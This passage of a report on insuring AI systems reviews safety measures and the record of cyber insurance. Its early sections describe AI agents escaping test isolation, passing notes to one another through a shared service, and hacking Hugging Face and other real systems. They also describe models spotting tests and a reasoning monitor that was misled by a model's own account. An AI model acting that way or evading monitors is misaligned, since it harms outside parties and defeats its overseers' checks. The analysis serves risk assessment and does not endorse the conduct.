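| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
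| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two tests rank the models quite differently, so an insurer that saw only one set of results could easily misjudge a model. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the test environment, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. Opus 4.7 had one of the lower rates of severe harm in those exercises, but in the real incidents it attacked the same company in four separate runs.

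Anthropic doubts the exact percentages too. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often customers create similar situations.

Models can also recognise a test, which makes the results hard to interpret. Whenever a model did something severely harmful in the hacking exercise, its written reasoning correctly described at least part of the setting as fake. The model might have behaved better if the setting had seemed real, but Mythos 5 had described the real internet as a simulation while it attacked real systems. A model could also behave well only because it had noticed the test, which would make the result too reassuring. Researchers have begun to measure how easily a reader can tell an audit from ordinary use, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

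The software around a model also makes a large difference. OpenAI found in early experiments that its models' tendency to attack computer systems during a test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Developers often leave these protections out on purpose to find out the most a model can do. That is a good reason, but the result then describes the bare model rather than the product that a deployer insures.

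Developers also have to repeat the tests for each new model. Even among models Anthropic made over a fairly short period, the rate of trying to leave the test environment ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Developers can also use a program that monitors a model's written reasoning to catch problems that their tests missed.

OpenAI believes its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic tried similar monitors on records of its own incidents, and they caught most of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor's assessment relied on this claim. A monitor that relies on a model's account of events can repeat the model's mistakes. Another kind of monitor, which blocks attempts to leave a test environment,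 caught the Mythos 5 incident.

Monitoring can also become less effective when the developer changes the model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says in its safety overview that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text.

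OpenAI's tests also suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. So a model can follow restrictions better while becoming harder to check. An insurer might expect fewer losses from such a model but would find that harder to confirm.

Part of the concern is Astra's "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of the network several times before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, an insurance policy could still require monitoring of a model's reasoning even as that monitoring became steadily less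 useful.

### Were the rules missing in 2026, or did nobody follow them?

Isolation, access control and limits on network access are ordinary security engineering, and security standards included them long before large language models existed. They are useful for AI because they don't depend on predicting what a model will do. An agent with no route to the internet can't attack another company's servers, whatever it has learned in training.

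OpenAI intended its agents to have no direct internet access during the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) briefly describes the failure, and the company's longer technical report shows how much warning OpenAI had.

The agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and many of them shared a login. From May, they used the service to leave notes for one another. On June 27, an alarm alerted staff to this activity, but the people on call let the test continue. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of the service. The staff withdrew the shared login from new work, blocked the known weak points and reported the flaw to the supplier. Security tests resumed on July 7. The next day, agents began to reach the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw, and between July 11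 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the breach as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. That seems fair. Security engineers already knew to give users only the access they need, which is a reason not to share one login among hundreds of programs. They also knew to contain an intruder before restarting work.

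An inspector could not have listed the unknown flaw in advance. The established answer to unknown flaws is to use several independent barriers, so that one failure isn't enough to cause harm. OpenAI says that its controls had balanced security against usefulness, given its understanding of the threat at the time. It still considers the old fundamentals "as vital as ever", but now assumes that no single control is fully reliable. Isolation is less certain protection than a thick boiler plate because an AI system, unlike steam, can search for a hole that the inspector missed.

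Anthropic's four incidents involved a simpler mistake. All of them happened in test environments built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. Anthropic admits that it relied largely on "a single layer of defense" and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

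Anthropic was also slow to detect incidents. U.S. Representative Greg Casar complained in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed its own. Anthropic later found another incident from January 2026, which it had missed for about seven months.

After the incidents Anthropic asked the organisations that run such tests to follow a set of practices, which are unusually concrete for AI safety:

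- Keep the test environment off the internet by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, and fix what it finds.
- Confirm that each task has a solution.
- State the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".
- Monitor each run and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

An auditor could check most of these rules in an afternoon. The rule about solvable tasks is the most specific to AI, and OpenAI has figures that support it. Its hacking test had 898 tasks, and no model had solved 198 of them (22 per cent). Of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes, 93 per cent came from that unsolved group. The unsolved tasks may simply have been very hard, and agents that worked for longer had more time to find the notes, so the figures do not prove that impossible tasks caused the attack.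 They are still a good reason to remove such tasks, which takes little effort.

So the developers mostly failed to apply existing rules. The incidents also showed a need for a few new ones, such as the rule on solvable tasks and limits on communication between agents.

These rules help much less once a model needs the internet to do its job. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Commercial agents also need access to email, websites or company files. A deployer can restrict that access, as CaMeL does, but the agent's actions within those limits depend on the model's behaviour.

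### How the measures compare

The table applies the four tests for an enforceable practice to each measure. Isolation and access control do best, but they are the least specific to AI.

| Measure | Do people understand the failure? | Is the requirement measurable? | Can an outsider check it? | Does evidence link it to fewer losses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Partly: attackers keep finding new ways through | Yes: block rate and refusal rate | Yes, with permission to attack the system and proof of where it runs | Strong evidence of blocking in tests, none on losses |
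| Designs such as CaMeL | Yes, for actions that the rules cover | Yes: the forbidden actions | Yes, by reading the rules and trying to break them | Sound reasoning and simulated attacks |
| Training against bad behaviour | Poorly, although cheating in training is one known cause | Partly: benchmark scores | Yes, with access to the model | Improvement on unseen tests, which may not survive later training |
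| Evaluations before release | Partly: a test finds only the failures it looks for | Yes, for a fixed test | Yes, with access to the model | Weak: they missed the behaviour behind the 2026 incidents |
| Monitoring of reasoning | Partly: the written reasoning may mislead the monitor | Partly: the share of staged incidents caught | Only with the developer's internal records | Replays of past incidents, with one important miss |
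| Isolation and access control | Mostly: unknown software flaws remain | Yes: which connections and logins exist | Yes, by inspection and attempted escape | Sound reasoning, and Anthropic's view that isolation would have prevented its four incidents |

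## How can an insurer price a safety measure whose effect is unknown?

An insurer can price a safety measure without being sure that it works. It multiplies the amount the measure could save in claims by the chance that it works, and takes the result off the premium. For most AI measures that chance is a guess, and correcting a wrong guess can take a great many claims.

### A worked example

The company in this example is invented, and so are its figures. It lets an AI agent pay its suppliers' invoices. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a fraudster's email tricks the agent into sending away $1 million, so the expected loss is

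0.02 × $1,000,000 = $20,000

That is 2 per cent of the sum insured, before expenses and profit. For comparison, Trout puts typical premiums for technology companies' professional liability cover at 0.3 to 3 per cent of the policy limit.

The company then buys a filter that looks for fraudulent instructions in incoming email. The seller says it halves the chance of a loss. If so, the expected loss falls to $10,000, and the insurer could take 50 per cent off the part of the premium that covers losses. The insurer's running costs stay the same, so the credit should not apply to the part that covers them.

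Now suppose the insurer thinks there is an even chance that the filter does nothing:

0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $20,000 = $15,000

That justifies a credit of only 25 per cent. The right credit is either 50 per cent or nothing, so 25 per cent is certain to be wrong, but it is the best the insurer can set for now.

This risk remains even with many customers. If 1,000 companies buy the same filter, the insurer collects $15 million to cover their losses. It should expect to pay about $10 million if the filter works and $20 million if it doesn't. Good and bad luck largely even out across 1,000 companies, but a mistake about the filter makes all their premiums too high or too low together. A cautious insurer might therefore give a discount of less than 25 per cent.

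Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, set out a simple formula for pricing AI agents:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, and exposure is how much the customer uses the agent. "Accumulation" is a surcharge for the risk that one fault harms many customers at once. The filter would affect the premium through the "system" factor, which adjusts for the agent's design and safeguards. A system factor of 0.75 would lower the premium from $25,000 to $18,750, assuming a profit margin of 20 per cent and no other adjustments.

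Trout and colleagues want insurers to adjust premiums for safeguards even when their effect is hard to quantify. They note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security.

A good engineering argument can justify a larger credit before there are any claims. Trout and colleagues say that CaMeL, which uses the software around an agent to limit what the agent can do, deserves a better price than defences that only try to spot suspicious text. If the insurer in the example put the chance that such a design halves the risk at 90 per cent, the credit would be 45 per cent, though the 90 per cent would still be a judgement.

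### How many claims would settle it?

The insurer could check the filter's effect by comparing companies that have it with companies that don't. But with 100 companies in each group, the insurer would expect one loss in a year with the filter and two without it, and chance could easily reverse those numbers.

Statisticians usually plan for two kinds of error. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which they call 80 per cent power, and only a 5 per cent chance of seeing an effect if there is none. The size of each group is then roughly

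n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the yearly chances of a loss without and with the filter. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 per cent and the 80 per cent. For a fall from 2 to 1 per cent,

n = 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The insurer needs about 2,300 policy-years in each group, where a policy-year is one customer insured for one year. By then it would have paid $69 million for roughly 69 losses.

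| Effect of the filter | Policy-years needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a loss falls from 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| Yearly chance of a loss falls from 2% to 1.8% | 73,000 |
| Yearly chance of a near miss falls from 20% to 10% | 200 |

Many businesses deploy similar AI products, so an insurer could collect 4,600 policy-years of data. With 460 such customers, half of them using the filter, this would take ten years. The insurer could learn much faster if it also recorded near misses, such as payments that staff stopped at the last moment. But it would have to assume that the filter stops large frauds as well as small ones, and customers would have to report events that cost them nothing.

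Developers, by contrast, are so few that even ten years without a loss would barely change the price. Five developers insured for ten years supply 50 policy-years. Suppose all five adopt a measure with the same claimed effect as the filter and none has a loss. The chance of that record is 61 per cent if the measure works and 36 per cent if it does nothing. An insurer that began with even odds should then be about 62 per cent confident that the measure works, which raises the credit from 25 to 31 per cent.

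Insurers can price a safety measure more easily when they have many claims to study, as car insurers do. A study of Mazda models from 2015 to 2023, reported in Claims Journal (2026), found that features such as automatic emergency braking reduce claims. Even so, answers can take years. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Impact of Honda Accord collision avoidance features on claim frequency* (2022) was the fifth version of the same study, and the first, in 2015, had found statistically significant results for only six of its 15 estimates. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) think insurers may cope well with self-driving cars for similar reasons, since crashes are hard to hide. They are much less hopeful about chatbots and agents.

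Careful customers are more likely to buy safety measures, so they may have fewer claims even if the measure does nothing, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. The Highway Loss Data Institute faced this problem with motorcyclists who paid extra for anti-lock brakes, and used their car insurance claims as a sign of how carefully they drove in general. An AI insurer could similarly check whether companies with the filter also have fewer claims for losses the filter can't affect, such as burglaries.

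### When the product changes first

All these calculations assume that the filter, the agent and the fraudsters' methods stay the same while the claims come in. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, a customer that kept upgrading could start a one-year policy with one agent and end it with one that handles tasks eight times as long. They add that customers change how they use AI during the policy, and may or may not update their safeguards.

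Suppose evidence loses half its value each year. An insurer with 200 customers in each group then has, at most, the equivalent of

200 + 100 + 50 + 25 + … = 400 policy-years

in each group, however long it waits. To reach 2,300 it would need 1,150 customers in each group. Five developers would never supply more than the equivalent of ten policy-years between them.

According to Trout and colleagues, the cycle of building an AI agent, releasing it and learning from its use takes about eight months, compared with about ten years for cars. Developers can therefore correct a known fault quickly, but each correction makes past claims less useful for predicting losses from the new product.

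Insurers have a standard way to deal with thin records, called credibility weighting. They blend the customer's own record with the average for similar customers:

estimated risk = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × class average

Z is the weight on the customer's own record. A common formula is

Z = n ÷ (n + k)

where n is the number of years on record. The number k is large when results depend mostly on luck and small when customers differ a lot from one another.

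Suppose that half the companies in the example's class have a 1 per cent yearly chance of a loss and half have a 3 per cent chance, and the insurer can't tell which are which. The variance due to luck is 0.0195 and the variance between companies is 0.0001, so k is 195. If a company has had no losses in five years, its record gets a weight of 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5 per cent. The company's estimated risk falls from 2 per cent to 1.95 per cent, and its expected loss falls from $20,000 to $19,500. For a company with one loss in those five years, the expected loss rises to $24,500.

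The reward for five clean years is small because even the riskier companies have an 86 per cent chance of going five years without a loss. The method keeps the insurer from reading too much into luck, but it needs a trustworthy class average, which AI insurers do not yet have. If they have to guess the average as well, giving it 97.5 per cent of the weight doesn't help much.

### What testing can replace

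Trout and colleagues suggest using test results in place of the missing claims data. Tests measure the current version of the system, and testers can run the same agent with and without a safety measure to separate the measure's effect from the habits of its buyers.

Suppose the agent in the example receives 20 fraudulent emails a year and has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling for each, or about a 2 per cent chance of being defrauded in a year. To detect a drop to 0.05 per cent per email, testers would need about 47,000 staged emails with the filter and 47,000 without it. That is far more than 2,300, but software can generate and send them, and a staged fraud doesn't cause a $1 million loss.

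A smaller test can still set a limit on the risk. Suppose the agent with the filter handles 3,000 staged emails without a failure. If its real failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of a perfect score would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the insurer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials.

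At 20 emails a year, however, a limit of 0.1 per cent per email is a limit of 2 per cent a year, which is the risk the insurer had already assumed without the filter. The real risk may be much lower, but this test can't show it. The agent would have to pass 6,000 trials to bring the limit down to 1 per cent a year.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers took 30 frauds and reworded each one 100 times, the agent might react to the type of fraud and ignore the wording. The insurer would then have only 30 independent trials, and the limit would be 9.5 per cent per email.

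More trials won't help if they don't resemble real use. A fraudster who learns that the filter catches 30 types of fraud will look for another type. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, considers current AI evaluations unfit for underwriting (Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*). Most evaluations score a model on fixed tasks in controlled conditions. According to Global Reinsurance, the broker thinks these tests do not fully capture how models behave in ambiguous situations.

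Even with a realistic test, an insurer setting a price still has to know how many fraudulent emails arrive and what a failure costs. Trout and colleagues think it can often estimate the cost from similar mistakes by human employees and measure usage from the model supplier's records. These sources are sensible, but someone has to show that the test results and these estimates together predict losses. Joerg Proeve, an adviser to insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that he has seen no public demonstration of this. Pricing is easier when the policy insures against the poor test result itself, as Munich Re's cover does for models that fall below an agreed accuracy.

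### Giving the credit anyway

Car insurers once gave discounts for anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that a driver can steer while braking hard. Evans, a General Motors researcher, called their benefits on the test track convincing but their effect on crashes in real traffic less clear.

The insurer USAA gave a discount of 5 to 10 per cent for anti-lock brakes. In 1995 it told 2.5 million customers that it was ending the discount because claims for cars with and without the brakes were virtually the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurers Doubt Value of Anti-Lock Brakes* (1995). The brakes make the pedal vibrate, and some drivers mistook this for a fault and pumped the pedal, which lengthened the stopping distance. Insurers said other drivers went faster because they trusted the brakes. Manufacturers were annoyed because insurers had urged them to fit the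 brakes.

USAA had to keep the discount in New York, New Jersey and Florida, where the law required it. Florida Statutes' *Insurance discounts for specified motor vehicle equipment* (2024) still requires it.

Later evidence was more favourable to anti-lock brakes. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, studied crashes from 1995 to 2007, after a campaign to teach drivers how to use the brakes. Its *Technical Report on the Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars* (2009) found almost no net effect on fatal crashes, but Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009) reports that the same study found 6 per cent fewer non-fatal crashes in cars. So a discount of about 5 per cent may have been reasonable, though USAA had no reason to think so from its claims in 1995. Part of the effect seems to have depended on how people used the brakes, which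 a test track could not show.

A credit for the invented filter could go wrong in similar ways. If the filter costs $4,000 a year and earns a credit of $5,000, the company gains $1,000 by buying it, even if the filter does nothing. Having an employee phone the supplier before any large payment to a new account might be a better precaution. Suppose this costs $5,000 and cuts the risk by 80 per cent, but the insurer gives no credit for it because it can't check that anybody makes the calls. An insured company then has a reason to choose the filter, because it can prove the purchase with a receipt. Schwarcz and Wolff expect some insurers to go further and require "symbolic safeguards" that protect customers in court without making their systems safer.

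The company's managers may also take the discount as proof that the agent is safe. If they stop approving its larger payments and the underlying risk rises from 2 to 3 per cent, a working filter lowers it only to 1.5 per cent. If the filter is useless, the insurer collects $15,000 to cover an expected loss of $30,000.

Once many companies have paid for the filter, it becomes hard to replace, because its makers will defend it and a better method has to earn its own credit from scratch. Liability law can add to the problem. Trout explains that courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. A liability insurer with no competitors could have a reason to bring every customer up to the usual standard but not to raise that standard, because a higher one would make more of its customers negligent.

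### Can insurers manage without a price for safety?

Trout accepts that pricing each company's AI risk will be hard, but he argues that insurers have other ways to influence their customers. They can make a precaution a condition of the policy, as cyber insurers have done with extra login checks. He suggests insurers could require AI vendors to protect their products against planted instructions.

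An insurer needs less evidence to make a safety measure a policy condition than to set an exact credit for it. The filter costs $4,000 a year and saves $10,000 a year if it works, so requiring it makes sense if it has more than a 40 per cent chance of working. If it cost $500, a 5 per cent chance would be enough. Insurers can reasonably require cheap precautions on fairly weak evidence, but to require an expensive one they need an estimate of its effect that is nearly good enough to set a credit. A condition also makes it harder to learn whether the measure works, because once every customer has the filter, the insurer has nobody to compare them with. And a customer who dislikes the condition can go to an insurer that doesn't impose it.

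Trout also argues that even crude premiums restrain the industry, which depends on a distinction between activity and care. A driver's activity is the number of miles driven, and care is how cautiously the driver drives each mile. Trout thinks a premium that rises with activity but ignores care would still do some good, because competition pushes AI companies to release products faster and more widely than is best for society.

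The invented company's agent pays 10,000 invoices a year, so an expected loss of $20,000 comes to $2 per invoice. Suppose the insurer charges exactly that. Giving the agent another 5,000 invoices would save the company $1.50 each in staff time but add $2 each to the premium, so the company leaves them to its staff. That is the right decision for an agent without a filter, since the expected harm is greater than the saving.

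If the filter works, it cuts the expected loss from $2 to $1 per invoice. The filter costs 40 cents per invoice, so the full cost of letting the agent pay an invoice is $1.40. The best outcome is for the company to buy the filter and give the agent the extra invoices. But if the premium stays at $2 with or without the filter, it discourages the company from letting the agent pay invoices and gives it no financial reason to buy the filter.

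Trout concedes that such pricing "may struggle to induce efficient care levels". A company that buys the filter anyway pays $2 to insure a $1 risk. Trout and colleagues warn that responsible companies may decline cover if they think they are overpaying, which would leave the insurer with riskier companies.

The premium also has to depend on the activity that causes the harm. Revenue or customer numbers may be a fair guide to that activity for a deployer, but they are a worse guide for a developer, whose agents can cause harm without serving customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests.

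## What happened when cyber insurers faced unproven security measures?

Cyber insurance pays for losses from hacking, stolen data and similar events. After a surge in claims that began in 2019, insurers started turning away companies that lacked certain security measures. They chose the measures mostly on experts' advice, because hardly anyone had used claims data to test whether the measures worked. AI insurers are now in a similar position, and scholars disagree about how much these insurers can learn from cyber insurance.

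### High hopes in 2012

One insurer covered computer losses as early as the late 1970s, but the market only began to grow quickly after California passed a law in 2002 that required companies to notify people whose data had been stolen. The victims could then sue, and companies wanted insurance to pay for the lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study that put the average legal cost at $1.07 million per breached company, compared with $170,000 for notifying the victims.

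In October 2012 the US government invited 60 insurers, risk managers, academics and others to discuss why the cyber insurance market was still small. The official record, the Department of Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity Insurance Workshop* (2012), quotes an earlier government paper that called cyber insurance a potentially "effective, market-driven way of increasing cybersecurity". Insurers would charge less to companies that protected themselves well. Tyler Moore, a computer scientist, told the workshop that this would also give insurers a reason to find out which measures worked. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, supporters thought that renewing policies every year would help insurers keep up with new threats better than regulators could.

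Many participants said there were no agreed standards or metrics for security, so insurers struggled to compare one company with another. One insurer estimated that only about 5 per cent of cyber incidents became public, and insurers were reluctant to share their own records with competitors.

Jason Averill, a government fire safety engineer, presented fire insurance as a possible model. He said that fire is largely a matter of physics and that its causes are stable enough for experts to predict losses. Arson accounts for only about 7 per cent of American fires. Hackers, by contrast, keep changing their methods, and one attack can affect millions of computers. An insurer who disliked the comparison objected that in cybersecurity "everyone" is trying to burn down your house. A social scientist argued that even fire insurers don't care whether homes are safe and only want enough data to set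 the right price.

Insurers later proposed a shared collection of anonymised incident records. Castelli (2015), in *DHS panel identifies information-sharing categories to support cyber insurance*, reported that a government panel had concluded the collection would succeed only if victims were willing to describe their own security failings. In 2022 President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but the requirement had not taken effect by October 2025.

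### Questionnaires and ransomware

Insurers mostly assessed applicants with long questionnaires that asked, for example, whether a company encrypted its data and had a plan for responding to an attack. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, most insurers then based the premium on the company's revenue and industry and gave little weight to its security. Technical inspections were expensive, and an insurer that insisted on one risked losing the customer to a less demanding competitor.

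Insurers also learned less from claims than they could have. After an attack on a company, its insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. Some lawyers don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because people suing the company could use it as evidence. Trout, who disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff on much else, adds that lawyers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings even with the company itself, which makes it harder for the company to prevent the next attack.

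In 2019 and 2020, insurers faced a huge, unexpected rise in claims for ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers.

Insurers also became stricter about security. Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker, drew up a list of 12 "controls", the industry's word for security measures. They included multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, and endpoint detection, which monitors each computer for signs of an attack. A company that fell short on any of the 12 was more likely to be refused cover, so many controls had in effect become policy conditions.

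### Which controls went with fewer incidents?

In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan published *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, which it described as an industry first. The paper compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims data from November 2020 to November 2021. Marsh McLennan said the sample consisted of "hundreds" of questionnaires. The paper counted both paid claims and reported events that caused no insured loss as incidents. Across all industries, 9.6 per cent of companies had an incident.

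For each control, Marsh McLennan calculated

signal strength = chance of an incident without the control ÷ chance of an incident with it

A signal strength of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often as companies with it. A value below 1 means that companies with the control had incidents more often.

| Control | Signal strength | Share of companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
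| Software that enforces secure settings ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Tools that manage administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fake phishing emails to test staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |
| MFA for remote login | 1.25 | Not given |
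| MFA for administrators' accounts | 0.85 | Not given |
| MFA for the most sensitive data and systems | 0.84 | Not given |
| All three uses of MFA together | 1.44 | Not given |

Most insurers had been emphasising endpoint detection, MFA and restrictions on powerful accounts. Endpoint detection and account restrictions did well in the study, but MFA did not. Marsh McLennan argues that MFA works only when a company uses it everywhere, which is plausible because an attacker needs only one unprotected login. However, the analysts tested the uses of MFA in combination only after the separate results had disappointed them, which makes a chance finding more likely.

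The high figure for hardening depends on very few companies. Suppose the sample contained 500. Since 96 per cent had the control, only 20 would have lacked it. The published figures would then correspond to about 9 incidents among those 20 companies and 39 among the other 480:

(9 ÷ 20) ÷ (39 ÷ 480) ≈ 5.5

With only 20 companies in one group, the true ratio could easily be anywhere from about 3 to 8. So hardening probably goes with fewer incidents, but it may not deserve to rank first. An insurer also can't use it to tell many customers apart, because nearly all of them have it.

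### The newer figures

Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise in 2025 with thousands of companies, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* reports that companies which regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13 per cent less likely to have a serious incident. Response planning ranked fourth among the controls, behind endpoint detection, network monitoring and staff training.

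According to a summary by TechIntelPro, companies with phishing-resistant MFA, which is designed to stop criminals from tricking users into handing over a login code, were 9 per cent less likely to have a breach. The summary also reports that each additional 25 per cent of computers with endpoint detection was associated with 10 per cent fewer breaches. If these reductions compound, full coverage corresponds to about 34 per cent fewer breaches than no coverage. The 2023 signal strength of 2.23 corresponds to 55 per cent fewer incidents. The two studies measured coverage and incidents differently, so the lower figure does not prove that endpoint detection has become less effective.

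Effects this small are hard to detect. If 9.6 per cent of companies without rehearsals have an incident in a year, a study would need about 8,200 companies in each group to detect a 13 per cent reduction reliably, by the usual formula for sample size. It would need about 17,500 in each group to detect the 9 per cent reduction linked to phishing-resistant MFA.

Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that many more companies had adopted the main controls by 2025, and that companies now differed in how well they deployed and maintained them. The Marsh McLennan study stresses "comprehensive deployment and proper configuration" (quoted in Beard, *Marsh report urges focus on proper implementation of security controls*, 2025). A yes-or-no question about whether a company has a control misses most of that difference.

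### Good controls or careful companies?

In 2023 Marsh McLennan left response planning out of its analysis, which covered only controls that it expected to have a large effect on how often incidents happen. Two years later, response planning ranked fourth at predicting incident frequency. Rehearsing for a breach might help directly, by exposing a weakness or by teaching staff to stop a small intrusion before it becomes a serious one. But companies that rehearse probably also take security seriously in other ways, which could by itself explain the ranking.

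The figures for fixing software flaws raise the same suspicion. The target for fixing high-severity flaws had a higher signal strength than the target for critical flaws, even though critical flaws are more dangerous. Only 24 per cent of companies aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week, and they may have been the most careful companies.

Marsh McLennan also tested each control separately, although it notes that companies with one control tend to have others. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose control A halves the yearly risk of an incident from 10 to 5 per cent, and control B does nothing. Of 1,000 companies, 450 have both, 450 have neither, 50 have only A and 50 have only B. The 500 companies with B then expect 27.5 incidents:

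450 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.10 = 27.5

The 500 companies without B expect 47.5. Control B is useless, yet its signal strength is 47.5 ÷ 27.5, or about 1.7, which is higher than the study's figure for quickly fixing critical flaws.

Differences between companies could also hide a real benefit. Large companies may be more likely to use MFA and more attractive to criminals, which would make MFA look worse than it is. Incident rates also varied by industry, with 18.8 per cent of educational organisations having an incident, compared with 7.0 per cent of manufacturers. Marsh McLennan attributes education's higher rate to weaker controls, but schools and universities may also be easier or more frequent targets for other reasons. A better study would compare companies of similar size, in the same industry and with the same other controls.

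Even a security measure that protects the company using it may not reduce the total number of attacks. Trout notes that when one company improves its security, others can become more attractive targets. A thief blocked by multi-factor authentication at one company may try another. The first company would then have fewer claims, but an insurer that covered both would save little.

Marsh McLennan has a commercial interest in these results because it earns money by arranging insurance and advising companies on risk, and its 2023 report invites readers to contact its representatives. In its favour, it published the poor figures for MFA even though insurers were already demanding it. But the data are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the calculations or adjust for company size.

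### Will AI insurers repeat this record?

Schwarcz and Wolff think that AI insurers will face all the same problems. Companies have good reasons to hide AI incidents, so insurers will have few claims to learn from. Most insurers lack the expertise to inspect an AI system, and customers will resist intrusive inspections. Schwarcz and Wolff also conclude that insurers will find it "nearly impossible" to link premiums to AI protections, because there is less agreement about how to make AI safe than there was about computer security. They would prefer regulators to require incident reports, tests and audits now, instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data.

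In a 2025 IBM study, 13 per cent of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 per cent of those had no access controls for their AI systems. This is weak evidence for access controls without the equivalent figure for companies that had no breach. If 97 per cent of those companies also lacked access controls, the study would show no connection between access controls and breaches.

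Trout replies that cyber insurers have recently started to solve their information problem. Some now scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses, with help from cloud companies that already hold much of the information they need. There is some evidence that scans are useful. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* reports that Marsh McLennan compared thousands of companies that had incidents with companies that did not, and found that 14 of Bitsight's security measures were correlated with incidents. Bitsight sells those measures, and careful companies probably score well on them for many reasons. Still, a scan doesn't depend on the customer's honesty or memory, and an insurer can repeat it during the policy.

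Trout also points out that insurers have come to agree on requiring MFA and endpoint detection, which he takes as proof that lasting protections can be found. But insurers can agree on a control that does little. Endpoint detection did well in both Marsh McLennan studies, while the evidence for MFA is much weaker. Insurers do seem able to change what companies do. Companies widely adopted the controls after insurers began to demand them, although the ransomware attacks were another good reason to do so.

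Trout's third argument is that cyber insurance is profitable. He reports an industry loss ratio of 32.4 per cent in 2017, despite two major attacks that year: WannaCry, which cost insurers about $60 million, and NotPetya, which cost them about $3 billion. Among the insurers that wrote the largest and most complex policies, only the worst 5 per cent or so had loss ratios above 100 per cent between 2015 and 2017. These are respectable results for a new kind of insurance. But Trout himself says that a ratio below 40 per cent suggests insurers are charging too much, and that it is hard to tell from the industry's figures whether they price individual customers accurately. Insurers also protected themselves by excluding or capping cover for some catastrophes.

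Loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when companies suddenly moved to remote work and criminals exploited the confusion. The pandemic probably made losses worse, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Marsh McLennan dates the surge in ransomware from 2019, as do Schwarcz and Wolff.

The later recovery doesn't show that the required controls worked. An insurer that pays $9 million in claims on $10 million of premiums has a loss ratio of 90 per cent. If it doubles its prices and keeps the same customers, the ratio falls to 45 per cent even if its claims don't change. Trout says that premiums have since returned to their earlier level too, which suggests that claims per customer fell. Better controls may have contributed, but so may narrower cover, the end of lockdowns or a change in criminals' methods.

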